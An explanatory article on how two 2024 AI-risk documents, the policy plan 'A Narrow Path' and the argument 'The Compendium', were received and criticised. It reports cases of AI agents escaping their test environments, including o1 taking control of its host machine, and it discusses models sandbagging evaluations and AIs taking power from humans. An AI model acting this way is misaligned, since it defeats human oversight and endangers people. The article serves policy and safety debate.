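# Reception and criticism of A Narrow Path and The Compendium

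## What the two documents say and where they were discussed

*A Narrow Path* and *The Compendium*, both published in October 2024, are about the risk that artificial intelligence will drive humanity extinct. *A Narrow Path* is a policy plan of about 80 pages for keeping anyone from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) for at least 20 years. *The Compendium* is a general argument, for readers with no background in the field, that the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that humans do) puts everyone in danger.

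Andrea Miotti contributed to both documents. *A Narrow Path* came from the staff of ControlAI, a campaign group that he founded and directs. It had been circulating for some days when Miotti, davekasten and Tolga (2024), the last two under their account names, posted it on 7 October on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. Connor Leahy, Gabriel Alfour, Chris Scammell, Adam Shimi and Miotti wrote *The Compendium*. Leahy was chief executive of the AI company Conjecture, where Scammell was chief operating officer and Alfour was a researcher. Leahy, Alfour and colleagues (2024) announced the document on LessWrong on 31 October. Most people associate it with Leahy, but when the host of the Future of Life Institute's podcast introduced him as the author, he replied that this was "very generous".

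### The plan in A Narrow Path

*A Narrow Path* assumes that AI threatens extinction and spends little time defending that premise. It asks what response would solve the problem for at least 20 years and leave the world stable afterwards, with countries coordinating and no single country imposing its will. The authors said they had found no other plan that tried to deal with the whole problem, "so we made one". They also said that nobody had a full solution and that they expected to revise their plan.

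In *AI #84*, an issue of his weekly AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) pointed out that most policy proposals start from what a legislature might pass this year, whereas Miotti and his co-authors started from their goal and worked backwards. He advised readers to read their proposal as a claim that certain measures would plausibly be enough and that nobody had offered a less onerous set that would also be enough. On his reading, nobody involved wanted the whole agenda written into law at once.

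The plan has three phases. In Phase 0, Safety, countries would immediately set up laws and institutions to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1, Stability, would create international institutions strong enough for the restrictions to survive rivalry between states and defection by governments or private groups. In Phase 2, Flourishing, once the danger is in check, scientists would work out how to build "transformative AI", which is powerful enough to remake the economy but stays under human control.

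Miotti gave two reasons for aiming to prevent superintelligence for 20 years in *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, an October 2024 episode of the Future of Life Institute's podcast. The first is that a fixed term lets people check whether the proposed measures, if all were in force, really would keep superintelligence from being built for that long. He compared this to working through a mathematical proof, as opposed to having a general feeling that a policy helps at the margin. The second is that governments are slow, and so is the founding of a new science. He estimated that superintelligence would arrive in three to 15 years without intervention. The low figure drew on a recent estimate by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the high one allowed for the possibility that simply building bigger systems would stop producing improvements. He did not think the exact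 date mattered much, since five or ten years is already a hard deadline for a government to meet.

Phase 0 rests on four safety conditions, the limits on AI systems that the authors say must hold if superintelligence is to stay unbuilt:

1. No AIs improving AIs. If machines can improve themselves or one another at machine speed, the authors argue, any other cap on their intelligence will soon fail.
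2. No AIs capable of breaking out of their environment, that is, of getting beyond the computers and permissions their operators have given them.
3. No unbounded AIs. The developer of a system should be able to give a safety justification for it, an argument that it will stay within known limits when it has tools and acts in the world.
4. A ceiling on general intelligence, low enough that no system reaches a superhuman level across general tasks.

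The first condition could cover a lot of ordinary software, because programs have helped to write other programs for decades. To narrow it, the authors coined the term "found system" for software produced by mathematical optimisation rather than by a human programmer. A modern language model is a found system, unlike a spreadsheet, because its developers write the training procedure but an automatic search sets the billions of numerical weights that determine its behaviour. Nobody can tell from reading those weights what the model will do. Commenters and the authors first disagreed about whether this definition makes the rule bearable.

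Miotti concedes that the fourth condition has a different problem, which is that no one can measure general intelligence. He told the Future of Life Institute that AI today is where the study of heat was before reliable thermometers. People can tell that a mouse is cleverer than a flower, he said, but they have no scale on which to place GPT-4. Developers do have "scaling laws", empirical regularities linking the computation and data that go into a model to its performance. From these, a company can expect ten times the computation to give a stronger model, but it cannot predict at what point the model will write code as well as a professional or become good at persuading people.

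The plan therefore uses computation as a proxy, proposing licences for developing powerful AI, with compute thresholds (legal triggers set by the amount of computation used to train or run a model) to help decide who needs one. Miotti called compute the best proxy available but listed ways around it. Better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. Researchers had made models markedly stronger at no extra cost by changing how they spent computation in training. OpenAI's o1, then new, did much of its work while answering a question, which a limit on training alone would miss. He therefore wanted several layers of regulation, not thresholds alone. ControlAI kept the same combination in the brief for its later campaign, the Direct Institutional Plan, in which independent national regulators license developers above certain compute thresholds and general intelligence benchmarks.

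A Narrow Path also proposes a kill switch for models that misbehave and "hardware-enabled governance mechanisms", which are controls built into the equipment. The AI developer or the company supplying the computing power would be responsible for shutting the model down. A commenter on the LessWrong post understood this company-run switch as a stopgap until such hardware was widespread.

Abroad, the plan relies on a treaty and new international bodies. The best known of these is GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development, a joint laboratory in which the participating countries would pursue advanced AI together. One reader on LessWrong described the core idea as a variant of an AI Manhattan Project, but with a ban on competitors and attention to long-term stability. That description is fair, except that it omits that the laboratory's purpose is not to reach superintelligence first.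 Miotti said explicitly that even Phase 2 aims at transformative AI "as a tool", and that a science of intelligence with proper units of measurement should exist before anyone builds it. Even without superintelligence during the 20 years, he expected AI to automate most labour and completely change education and work within five to ten years.

### The argument of The Compendium

*The Compendium* addresses people who do not believe in the extinction risk and so have little reason to read the 80 pages of *A Narrow Path* on preventing it. Leahy and colleagues wrote that most of their points had appeared before but that nobody had put the "comprehensive worldview" in one place. They promised to keep revising the document as readers sent in corrections.

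The authors begin by arguing that AI companies are racing to build AGI and are converging on it by brute force, limited by money, chips and electricity rather than by a missing idea. They describe the people driving the race as well funded and ideologically committed to it. Large technology companies already back these people, and the authors expect governments to follow.

The Compendium treats the lack of a theory of intelligence, which Miotti had treated as an obstacle to regulation, as a reason for alarm. It argues that without such a theory nobody can show that AGI is far off or impossible, and it dismisses most of the debate over whether AGI can be built as pseudoscience. It relies instead on the observation that AI keeps overtaking people on one test after another. That trend is a reason to expect more of the same, but it cannot show how far AI will progress, and the lack of a theory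 is a problem for The Compendium's own forecast too.

The rest of the argument depends on the claim that once an AI can do every task a human can do on a computer, it can also do AI research. The authors' summary first defines AGI as AI that exceeds human intelligence, but the argument uses this lower bar. AI systems would then design their own successors, which would speed up progress and quickly lead to superintelligence, and later to systems that the authors compare to gods. *A Narrow Path* would ban AIs from improving AIs for this reason, so the two documents share this premise.

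The authors then turn to loss of control. They compare it to the way humans have wiped out other species, mostly without malice, while remaking the planet for their own purposes, and they do not assume that the machines will hate anyone. They argue that powerful entities control weaker ones, and that the weaker can resist only to the extent that the gap in power is small. They illustrate this with chess, where an average club player has perhaps one chance in a million against a grandmaster and essentially none against the best program. If the gap between AI and humanity were like that, human survival would depend on what the AI happened to be doing.

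Leahy and colleagues think that making such a system safe before it exists would take Nobel-level breakthroughs, billions or trillions of dollars, and progress in fields that have long resisted scientific understanding. They suspect there is not enough time. In their view, current technical work on AI safety is not on track, and current governance is "ill-equipped to stop the race". They also criticize what they call the reactive approach, in which regulators wait for a model to show a dangerous ability before acting. They object that people always dispute such moments when they come. Abilities once taken as proof of real intelligence come to be seen as routine software, so there is never a clear signal to act.

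The Compendium also says that the companies in the race have co-opted many of these safety and governance efforts, a charge that upset some readers more than the forecast of extinction did. It ends by urging humanity to reject the belief that whoever builds AGI first will gain extreme power, and the idea that building it is the great quest of the age. It calls for global institutions mature enough to handle the technology, and says individual readers can help by speaking publicly and organising.

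Readers can therefore judge the two texts separately. They can consistently accept everything in *The Compendium* and think the plan in *A Narrow Path* is hopeless, or think the plan would work but is unnecessary. Mowshowitz asked his readers to say openly whether they thought that superintelligence built under present conditions would turn out fine, that nobody would build it under those conditions, or that the world must, at almost any cost, stop anyone from doing so. Only people who give the third answer can dispute the plan as a way to reach a goal they share.

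### Where the discussion took place

Most of the written response appeared on LessWrong. *A Narrow Path* has 81 points and 12 comments in the site's list of posts for October 2024. *The Compendium* has 195 points and 52 comments, and only one post scored higher in the list for the days around 31 October 2024. The points are votes, weighted by each voter's standing on the site. Both posts were short summaries linking to a much longer text elsewhere, so readers could vote for either without reading the full text. The scores therefore probably measure sympathy with the documents' aims at least as much as judgement of their contents. The comments are better evidence of what readers thought of the contents, and several show close reading.

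The documents got far less attention on the EA Forum, where people in the effective altruism movement discuss how to do the most good. The announcement by Leahy and colleagues reached a score of 9 and received one comment, a question about the unit in a footnote on training costs. Another user linked to *A Narrow Path* and asked what people thought of it, but apparently got no answer.

Mowshowitz reviewed the plan in a long section of his newsletter, and MIRI's *October 2024 Newsletter* (2024) independently reviewed it in three sentences. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has warned about superintelligence for longer than almost anyone. It was sceptical of a fixed-term moratorium as opposed to "halting until humanity is truly ready to proceed", but liked that the authors had planned in decades rather than months. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Miotti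 agreed when his host on the podcast suggested that the ban should in principle last as long as the problem does, and that 20 years was a figure for people to rally around.

The authors discussed the documents mostly on podcasts. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that itself campaigns on AI risk, released its conversation with Miotti on 25 October 2024; the episode has had about 1,400 plays on one of the services that carry it. The institute's episode with Leahy, *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI* (2024), followed four weeks later. Miotti also appeared on the London Futurists podcast, in *A narrow path to a good future with AI, with Andrea Miotti*, and he and Scammell presented the two documents together at a free webinar on 9 November. The longest interview came the following spring, when Leahy and Alfour spoke for more than two and a half hours on Machine Learning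 Street Talk, in an episode titled *The Compendium* (2025).

In June 2025 Apart Research, which runs short research competitions, held one in which participants tried to find weak points in *A Narrow Path*. One entry became an EA Forum post, *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, about how the proposed treaty might fare in China.

Responses from outside this circle are hard to find. The discussion shows little sign of any coverage in major newspapers, and no AI company or government seems to have published a reply to either document at the time. Most of the people who argued over the documents in the autumn of 2024 were already worried about AI.

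## Whether the plan in A Narrow Path could work

Zvi Mowshowitz liked the aim of *A Narrow Path* but doubted that anyone could turn its rules into law. In *AI #84* he found a problem of definition or enforcement in each of the four safety conditions. A ban on AIs improving AIs has to account for engineers who already get much more done with a coding assistant or paste a chatbot's code into a project. He asked at what point more of this help would become the danger the plan is meant to prevent, and how anyone would stop it. On AIs that can break out of their environment, he thought the models of October 2024 were on the verge of escaping from a poorly protected one, and that many people would set them free on purpose. He expected developers to struggle to show that a system with tools would stay within bounds. A ceiling on general intelligence requires someone to define and measure general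 intelligence and enforce the limit.

Mowshowitz called A Narrow Path very far from a model bill and suspected that it laid out various details poorly. He still defended it as a claim about which measures would be enough, and said critics should argue that the measures would fail, that they are unnecessary, or that something less painful would work. He predicted that many would instead skim the text and complain about a world government or a "war on math".

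For people who share the goal, that is a fair way to assign the burden of proof. But his doubts weaken his defence, because a rule that nobody can define or enforce does nothing to make the plan sufficient. A critic can point this out without offering a less demanding plan.

### No AIs improving other AIs

The debate on LessWrong was mostly about the ban on AIs improving AIs. One commenter thought the ban wasn't worth including because it covered few dangers that the other conditions missed, or covered them badly, and would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful. The commenter wanted a plan with a lower "safety tax" (the benefits people give up for safety), built on the other conditions and on rules that respond to what models are found to do.

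One of the authors asked whether the commenter still thought so after reading the detailed policy, which applies only to systems found by an optimisation method and so leaves out most harmless software. The commenter replied that the rule was "still fairly onerous" because ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system run on weights found that way.

The rejoinder is right about the definition, but the rule only bans using found systems to improve other found systems, not the systems themselves.

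An optimiser is the program that adjusts a neural network's weights during training. All it does is improve AI, but the rule permits one that engineers wrote by hand because it is not a found system. If the rule forbade such optimisers, it would forbid machine learning altogether.

A chatbot that writes training code is a found system, and so is the model that the code trains. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that the clear case he wanted to prevent was GPT-4 helping considerably to develop GPT-5. He considered using an AI to transcribe a meeting of AI developers clearly acceptable. He would leave cases in between, such as an engineer using some code from a language model, to the courts.

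A neural network that designs chips, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaChip, is also a found system, and better chips let companies train stronger models. But Miotti said the policy does not cover chip design.

The definition therefore specifies which software must not do the improving, but not how direct or large its help must be to be prohibited. Most of the difficulty comes from the word "considerably". Leaving out chip design makes sense if a limit on computation covers the gains from better chips, but the plan then depends more on that limit.

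The commenter also complains that the rule adds little safety. This is correct if the ceiling on general intelligence holds, since a model below the ceiling could not do AI research by itself. But the ceiling may not hold, because nobody can yet measure general intelligence, and the rule is a backup in case it doesn't.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) proposes lighter requirements. Developers would have to understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested, even when AI does that work, and detect AI agents that misuse computing power, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs. Companies could accept these requirements far more easily than a ban. But the requirements are meant to make automated AI research safer and would not delay superintelligence by 20 years, so they do not answer Mowshowitz's challenge.

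### Better algorithms and a fixed limit

Another commenter, who had drafted a separate plan, thought the main weakness was that regulators cannot easily block better algorithms by watching large data centres. The computation needed to train a model with a given ability has been falling, so models trained under a fixed computation limit can become more capable.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates how fast better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given capability. The paper combines many test scores into one measure of capability, C, and relates it to training computation, F, by the equation C = k ln F + b, where k is how much capability a model gains from extra computation and b is the quality of its algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). With k at 0.168 and Δb at 0.297, the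 factor is about 6. The uncertainty is very wide, from 1 (no fall) to 50, largely because the estimate of k comes from only three families of models.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes a slower estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. By this estimate, the computation a model needs to perform equally well fell by half every 8.4 months, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 months to 14.3. The following figures show how far a fixed limit weakens as these rates compound.

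| Rate | Yearly fall in computation needed | Fall after 5 years | Fall after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every 14.3 months (slow end of the interval) | 1.8 times | 18 times | 110,000 times |
| Halving every 8.4 months (*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*) | 2.7 times | 140 times | 400 million times |
| Central estimate of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times | 7,800 times | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ times |

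Suppose a treaty forbids training runs of more than 10²⁷ operations. If the number of operations needed to train an equally capable model halves every 8.4 months, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations when the treaty begins would take about 7 × 10²⁴ five years later. After 20 years it would take 2.5 × 10¹⁸, which one top AI chip of 2024 could perform in about an hour.

That last figure is hard to believe, and there is evidence against extrapolating that far. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to a single change, the move from an older network design to the transformer used in today's language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of data. The gains were also much smaller for models trained with little computation, so a ban on large training runs might also slow algorithmic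 progress. The five-year figures are a better guide, and even the slowest of them means the limit must keep falling.

Miotti's answer to this is in the licensing scheme, under which regulators would compare AIs with human remote workers and treat a model that outperformed the workers as if it had crossed a compute threshold. Better algorithms would not weaken this test, because it measures ability directly. But the test requires a finished model and a developer willing to hand it over.

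The plan would also cap the total computing power of each data centre. Miotti borrowed the term "breakout time" from nuclear arms control for the time a cheat would need to complete a forbidden training run, and he wanted it to be years. But if a capped data centre would need ten years for the forbidden run at the start, at the 8.4-month halving rate it would need about 26 days five years later, unless regulators had lowered the cap.

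*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would restrict dangerous research as well as large training runs. This deals with the cause, but governments would have to police what scientists investigate, so the plan is more demanding than the one in *A Narrow Path*.

### Hidden chips and rival states

Lowering the limit brings smaller sites under the treaty, and enforcers have to find them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared the enforcement measures in eight proposals, including one by Miotti and colleagues with the same licences and kill switches as *A Narrow Path*. Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspections of declared sites to keep working as the limit falls, because inspectors can watch every chip there and cut the power if necessary. Tracking new chips should also remain possible, because few companies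 can make them.

They do not expect the search for hidden sites to remain effective. Satellites reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. If the number of chips needed halves every 8.4 months, a forbidden run that takes 100,000 such chips today would take about 700 in five years. Koopmanschap and Barten add that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and that between hundreds of thousands and millions have no known owner. If tracking of new chips works, inspectors need to find only the chips sold before the treaty, so every year of delay makes the search harder.

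A cheat could also spread one training run over many small sites. Miotti replied that this is inefficient, because chips exchange data much more slowly over the internet than inside one building, and that an international system could monitor and sanction countries that tried it.

The plan assumes that the powerful countries will join. It is modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, and Miotti also cited the ban on biological weapons. Both precedents have a mixed record. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret germ-weapons programme after signing the biological weapons ban. Miotti accepted that states sometimes defect. His main argument was that without a treaty, one country would have to force the others to stop, which risks nuclear war if one of them has nuclear weapons. This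 is a good reason to try for a treaty, but it does not make a treaty more likely to hold.

The entry on China in Apart Research's sprint is more specific about what could go wrong. *A Narrow Path* relies on national regulators that are independent of politicians, and the entry's author doubts that China's system allows any. Local officials might also shield a laboratory that brings growth and prestige. When Beijing first cracked down on air pollution, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until the central government sent its own inspectors. A company could train several models, each below the threshold, and merge them later. China would also lose less by leaving the agreement once it makes its own advanced chips.

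The author does not think an agreement with China is impossible, and suspects that the United States and its leading labs may be the bigger obstacle. China's civil nuclear industry accepts IAEA inspections even though its regulators answer to the Party, so a modest revision to the treaty could require competence and outside verification instead of independence. Keeping a self-sufficient power in the treaty is harder, and the author expects this to be the biggest challenge for any ambitious AI treaty.

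### How long a ban should last

MIRI objected to fixing the length of the moratorium in advance, and algorithmic progress supports the objection. When a 20-year ban ended, developers could immediately use two decades of improvements in algorithms and chips, whether or not anyone had learned to control the resulting AI. Without an end date, though, governments could argue indefinitely about whether humanity is ready. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets no end date and would postpone superintelligence until proper safeguards are in place, potentially for decades.

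Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a rival proposal by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040. The 20-year ban proposed in *A Narrow Path* would have ended only four years later, in 2044, if it had started in 2024. The two plans differ more on what is possible, since the AI Futures Project thinks people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it.

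### The source check and the red-teaming sprint

One LessWrong reader ignored the policies and checked the sources for four claims in the introduction, passing two and failing two.

The introduction says recent history shows that people can create AI to rival humanity. In a footnote, it cites a March 2023 *Scientific American* article whose author gave ChatGPT an IQ test and scored it at 155. The reader thought the claim was probably true but that the article did not support it.

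The next claim is that companies publicly call superintelligence a matter of "when" and not "if". The reader accepted it, citing an essay by the chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive and an OpenAI announcement of research grants. Another commenter objected that the essay was written in a personal capacity and that both sources use hedged phrases such as "could arrive". The objection is sound, and if the claims are marked more strictly, only one in four passes.

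The reader failed a claim that appealed to "reasonable" estimates without giving any. The reader passed the last claim, that there is a consensus about the extinction risk. Its footnotes cite Rishi Sunak, Ursula von der Leyen, Sam Altman and two well-known open letters. They also cite the Gladstone report, which the reader thought fell far short of showing that the US government recognises the risk.

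The reader thought the introduction was about as careful as other writing in the AI policy debate, and found its faults unsurprising in a text meant to persuade. The reader checked only the introduction, so the findings have no bearing on whether the policies would work. They still matter because the document is addressed to policymakers, whose staff may well start by checking the first footnote.

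ControlAI invited harsher criticism by holding a red-teaming (fault-finding) competition with Apart Research in June 2025. Entrants submitted written reports, and reviewers commented on them. Tolga Bilge and Dave Kasten, who co-wrote the plan, gave feedback on the China entry.

Gideon Daniel Giftson T reviewed all six policies of Phase 0. According to Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research*, which keeps a copy of the project page, he found vague definitions, technically unsound rules on AI capabilities, unfair licensing and no preparation for rare, extreme events. He wanted oversight to begin with chip manufacturing. This fits Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, which lists no controls on chip production in the proposal by Miotti and colleagues. He also called for a moratorium on general AI systems until the tools for analysing them catch up, but thought that even then nobody could guarantee 20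 years without superintelligence.

The reviewer called the analysis thoughtful and highlighted two of its points. The first was that a model could deliberately do badly on a test, known as "sandbagging", which would undermine the comparison with remote workers. The second was that Phase 0 gives states too little reason to join. The China entry made a similar criticism. Miotti answers that members would share the benefits of GUARD, the plan's joint laboratory, but GUARD is part of Phase 1. Countries would therefore take on the burdens before receiving any benefits, and the laboratory might not produce any.

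### The safety conditions in 2026

In October 2024, governments could have met the safety conditions largely by preventing things that had not happened yet, but by December 2026 they would have to reverse a good deal of what had happened since.

AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs and does a growing share of their research. One model helping considerably to develop the next, which Miotti called the clear case, has become normal practice. A ban would therefore cost the companies much more than it would have in 2024, which strengthens the objection that it is too unpopular. But the process it targets is now under way, which weakens the objection that a ban adds little safety. Mowshowitz's question about where to draw the line is still open. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, a project on AI that improves itself, observes that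 there is no consensus on which signs should trigger closer monitoring or a pause.

The evidence on AIs breaking out has also changed. Miotti's example in 2024 was OpenAI's o1, which was given a hacking exercise that was broken. It gained control of the virtual machine hosting the exercise, started a new copy of the exercise and solved that. Miotti noted that it got through one barrier and never left the server. Since then, AI agents have left their test environments and entered other organisations' systems. Miotti wanted companies to remove or constrain any ability to break out, and to withdraw a model if they could not. A strict reading of this requirement could take some of the most capable models out of use. A regulator could read it more loosely, since whether a model escapes depends on its containment as well as its abilities, but would then have to specify how strong the containment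 must be.

The same incidents count against any claim that today's agents are bounded, because developers had not predicted where their agents would go. Miotti's easy examples of bounded AI were narrow systems, such as a network that looks for cancer in scans. For a general system, he would accept proof that it could not do a particular dangerous thing, for example because it had never learned any chemistry. It is much harder to prove such a limit for an agent whose job is to use a computer as a person would.

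In principle, the ceiling on general intelligence has been weakened least, because regulators can set a new compute threshold at any time. But a threshold set in October 2024 and left unchanged would already be weaker by a factor of eight or nine at the 8.4-month halving rate, and by a factor of nearly 50 at the central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

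## Objections to The Compendium's argument, tone and account of other safety groups

Several readers of *The Compendium* on LessWrong could not find a detailed argument that very powerful AI would kill everyone. One of them, who had read the first section and skimmed the rest, called it a good overview but expected a sceptic to come away thinking "that sounds like a nice story". This commenter found only one argument for extinction, the comparison with humans wiping out less intelligent species. The commenter did not blame the authors, believing that nobody has a detailed and convincing argument, but wanted the summary changed so that readers would not expect one.

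Another reader identified a missing step in the argument. The chapter on catastrophe ends with the question of why a godlike AI would not care about humanity. The next chapter defines alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and explains why it is hard, but not why failure would produce an AI indifferent to people. Today's chatbots know a lot about human values and mostly act on them, so lay readers will expect a stronger AI to behave tolerably too. The Compendium needed to explain why a small difference in values would do far more damage as the AI grew more powerful. The reader suggested that one reason is how developers train chatbots, first to imitate every kind of character and then to avoid the bad ones. A malicious prompt, or a situation that resembles a story about a rogue AI, could bring a bad character back.

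A third commenter used the analogy to argue the opposite, saying that as humans became more intelligent they began to value animals, set up nature reserves and even tried to bring back the mammoth. The analogy therefore cannot settle the matter, though this version is not very comforting, since animals in a reserve live on human terms. The commenter advised that The Compendium should argue that superintelligence would disempower people and might have reasons to kill them. That is much easier to defend than a prediction that it would certainly kill them.

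The authors replied that several people had made the same complaint, with very technical readers making it far more often than others, and that they were working on better arguments. The analogy stayed prominent in the description of Leahy and Alfour's March 2025 podcast episode, *The Compendium*, which includes the phrase "intelligence domination" and again compares humanity's position with that of less intelligent species.

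### Whether the weak can control the strong

A commenter called Meme Machine rejected the principle behind the analogy, that powerful entities control weaker ones. Meme Machine argued that most armies could overthrow their civilian governments, yet most countries do not suffer constant coup attempts, even though nobody can read or edit a general's mind. A small man can drive a giant dump truck because he sits in the cockpit, and Meme Machine saw no reason why a powerful AI should lack one. Meme Machine also disliked the chess example, because chess is perfectly predictable and the world is chaotic. Chance does give a weaker side more openings, but it hampers both sides, and the side that makes better use of whatever can be predicted still has the advantage.

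Another commenter answered that the US military is not a single agent. A coup takes coordination, and subordinates would report American generals who ordered one. If so, the military obeys because no faction inside it is strong enough to take over, so it is a poor example of the weak controlling the strong.

A third commenter saw this explanation as a problem for The Compendium and asked why AIs would not face the same constraints. The commenter argued that a billion copies of a future GPT-7 would also have to organise a coup, avoid detection and hold on to power afterwards, and that people who talk about what "the AI" will do are treating those copies as one agent. The commenter still expected AIs to end up with most of the world's wealth and power, but thought they would more likely do so lawfully, by gaining rights and working through existing institutions.

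One reply was that copies of a model share their weights and therefore have very similar values, whereas no human leader can make a million copies of himself that share his goals. This point is strong for copies of one model but weaker for rival companies' models, which have different weights. Copies would also share good values if the original had them.

The same commenter argued that trade would not protect people either. Once AIs can do all work more cheaply than humans, people would have only their land and capital to offer, and an AI could gain more by taking these than by paying for them. The commenter compared this to the enclosures in England, when landowners took over common land.

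Another commenter objected that assuming AIs will obey laws even when breaking them would work better means assuming that researchers have almost completely solved alignment. People have often ignored the law when they thought they could get away with it. This commenter was also less worried about a billion copies of an AI than about one agent that improves itself until it can take over alone. The commenter who had explained why American generals don't stage coups added that AIs might set up a decent government among themselves and still have no reason to respect human rights, unless some of them cared about people more than people care about stray cats.

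The defender of the lawful route conceded that human influence might eventually fall that far, but argued that people might enhance their minds and might keep a place through trade and legal tradition, because AIs would inherit their institutions from humans, as humans never did from cats. By this point the two sides disagreed less about whether people would lose control than about how they would lose it and what would happen to them afterwards. A lawful handover would still confirm much of what The Compendium warns about, but it need not end in extinction.

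Another long comment disputed The Compendium's claim that alignment requires reconciling the values of different cultures and religions. The commenter thought developers could instead align an AI to a constitution with its own rules for settling conflicts and making amendments, so people would not have to agree on every value in advance. This proposal does not explain how to make a much more intelligent system follow the constitution, which is the harder part of the problem. The commenter agreed that a literally godlike AI would probably be catastrophic unless someone solved a very hard version of alignment, but was more optimistic about weaker systems.

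### The electricity figure and other errors

The Compendium named electricity as the most likely obstacle to building bigger AI systems. It said that data centres training modern AI use up to the yearly consumption of 1,000 average US households. A commenter pointed out that this comparison confuses power with energy.

Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy. An average US household uses 10,800 kilowatt-hours a year, which over 8,760 hours is an average power of about 1.23 kilowatts. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, counting cooling and other equipment, draws about 150 megawatts, as much as some 121,000 households, not 1,000.

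The commenter then looked for an interpretation that would make the original number correct, and found that it roughly matches the energy used in one training run.

| Quantity | Amount | Equivalent in average US households |
|---|---|---|
| Power of a cluster of 100,000 H100s | 150 megawatts | 121,000 |
| Power of the 16,000 H100s that trained Llama 3 405B | 24 megawatts | 19,000 |
| Energy to train Llama 3 405B | 41 million kilowatt-hours | 3,800 for a year |
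| Energy to train GPT-4, counting only its A100 chips | 18.5 million kilowatt-hours | 1,700 for a year |
| Energy to train GPT-4 if it had used H100s, counting only the chips | 9.7 million kilowatt-hours | 900 for a year |

The two results for Meta's Llama model differ by a factor of five because, on these assumptions, the training run lasted about a fifth of a year. An electricity grid has to supply all 24 megawatts throughout the run, however short it is, so power is what could limit larger clusters.

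The authors promised to check the maths and, if the commenter was right, to change both the numbers and the reasoning in the next minor version. No later message in the thread confirms that they did. In February 2026, a reader commenting on Alfour's *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026), a post about other safety groups, still thought The Compendium "obvs needs some updating". The reader questioned its opening lines about ideology and Big Tech, suggesting that the AI companies might mainly be after money and pointing out that they had become big technology companies themselves.

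*The Compendium*'s mistake about electricity made its point look weaker than it was, because clusters need far more power than it stated. But electricity had not stopped the expansion by the end of 2025, when the world's AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. That is 200 times the capacity of the cluster in the commenter's example.

Readers found other errors in the same chapter. *The Compendium* compared a $43,000 training cost for GPT-2 in 2019 with $20 today, but the first figure was for the full model and the second for a version less than a tenth of the size. Training the full model now costs about $250, so the cost had fallen about 170-fold, not 2,150-fold. The authors accepted this and said they would fix it. The unit "cost of training per 1m tokens" puzzled the only EA Forum commenter on *The Compendium*, and it means little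 without the size of the model and the efficiency of the chips. *The Compendium* also described a cluster due later in 2024 as the first with 100,000 chips, although xAI had had one since September.

A quoted estimate by the investor Paul Graham was more misleading. He said the cost of training a model to a given performance had fallen 100-fold a year for two years running. A commenter doubted this, calculating that a model like GPT-4, if it cost $100 million to train in 2023, would cost only $10,000 by March 2025. Estimates of algorithmic progress relevant to *A Narrow Path*'s compute limits are around three to six times a year, and cheaper chips could not plausibly make up the difference.

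The Compendium cited doubts about reports that OpenAI's o1 had been deceptive as an example of people explaining away signs of danger. A commenter replied that critics doubted the reports because the testers were measuring what o1 could do and had induced the deception. Leahy and his co-authors had heard this from several people and said they would reread the evidence and probably change the wording.

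### Tone and audience

The Compendium says in its prologue, "If you do nothing, evil triumphs, and that's it." A commenter warned that readers would take this to mean that AI developers were trying to do harm, decide that the authors did not understand the situation, and stop reading. The commenter also wanted "hateful" changed to "indifferent" in the phrase "machines of hateful competition", arguing that indifference is more likely and is enough to cause extinction. The authors replied that the adversarial tone was "an explicit choice", confined to the prologue, and that they would wait to see whether it put people off. Their reply answers the complaint about "evil" better than the one about "hateful", because their own argument does not require the machines to hate anyone.

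Another reader thought the title grandiose, and felt the same about *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay on the coming of AGI. Someone else advised the authors to admit early how crazy the danger sounds, because friends and relatives always asked first why an AI would want to kill anyone. One of the authors disagreed, saying that such hedging makes writers seem more uncertain and defensive than they are. But a writer can acknowledge a reader's disbelief without expressing doubt, and the technical readers also thought the document had failed to explain why an AI would want to kill anyone.

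The introduction began, "A few million years ago, something very strange happened." A commenter feared that this would turn away the roughly 40% of Americans who reject evolution, along with any politician who needs their votes. The comment set off a long argument about how much writers should tailor a message to its audience.

People disagreed about whether the argument should appeal to evolution, which creationists reject. One side said that evolution is true and that writers should explain their beliefs with the reasons that actually led to them. It thought arguments made up to please a particular group were usually worse, and that people were right to dismiss them. The other side agreed that every premise must be true, but thought there were enough true arguments about AI to leave some out, and that writers could explain the danger of AI to creationists without first talking them out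 of creationism. The first side replied that creationists could still follow the logic of an analogy with evolution. The second doubted that people who see a hundred supposedly urgent messages a week would make the effort, and proposed separate compendiums for different audiences, perhaps one for Democrats and one for Republicans.

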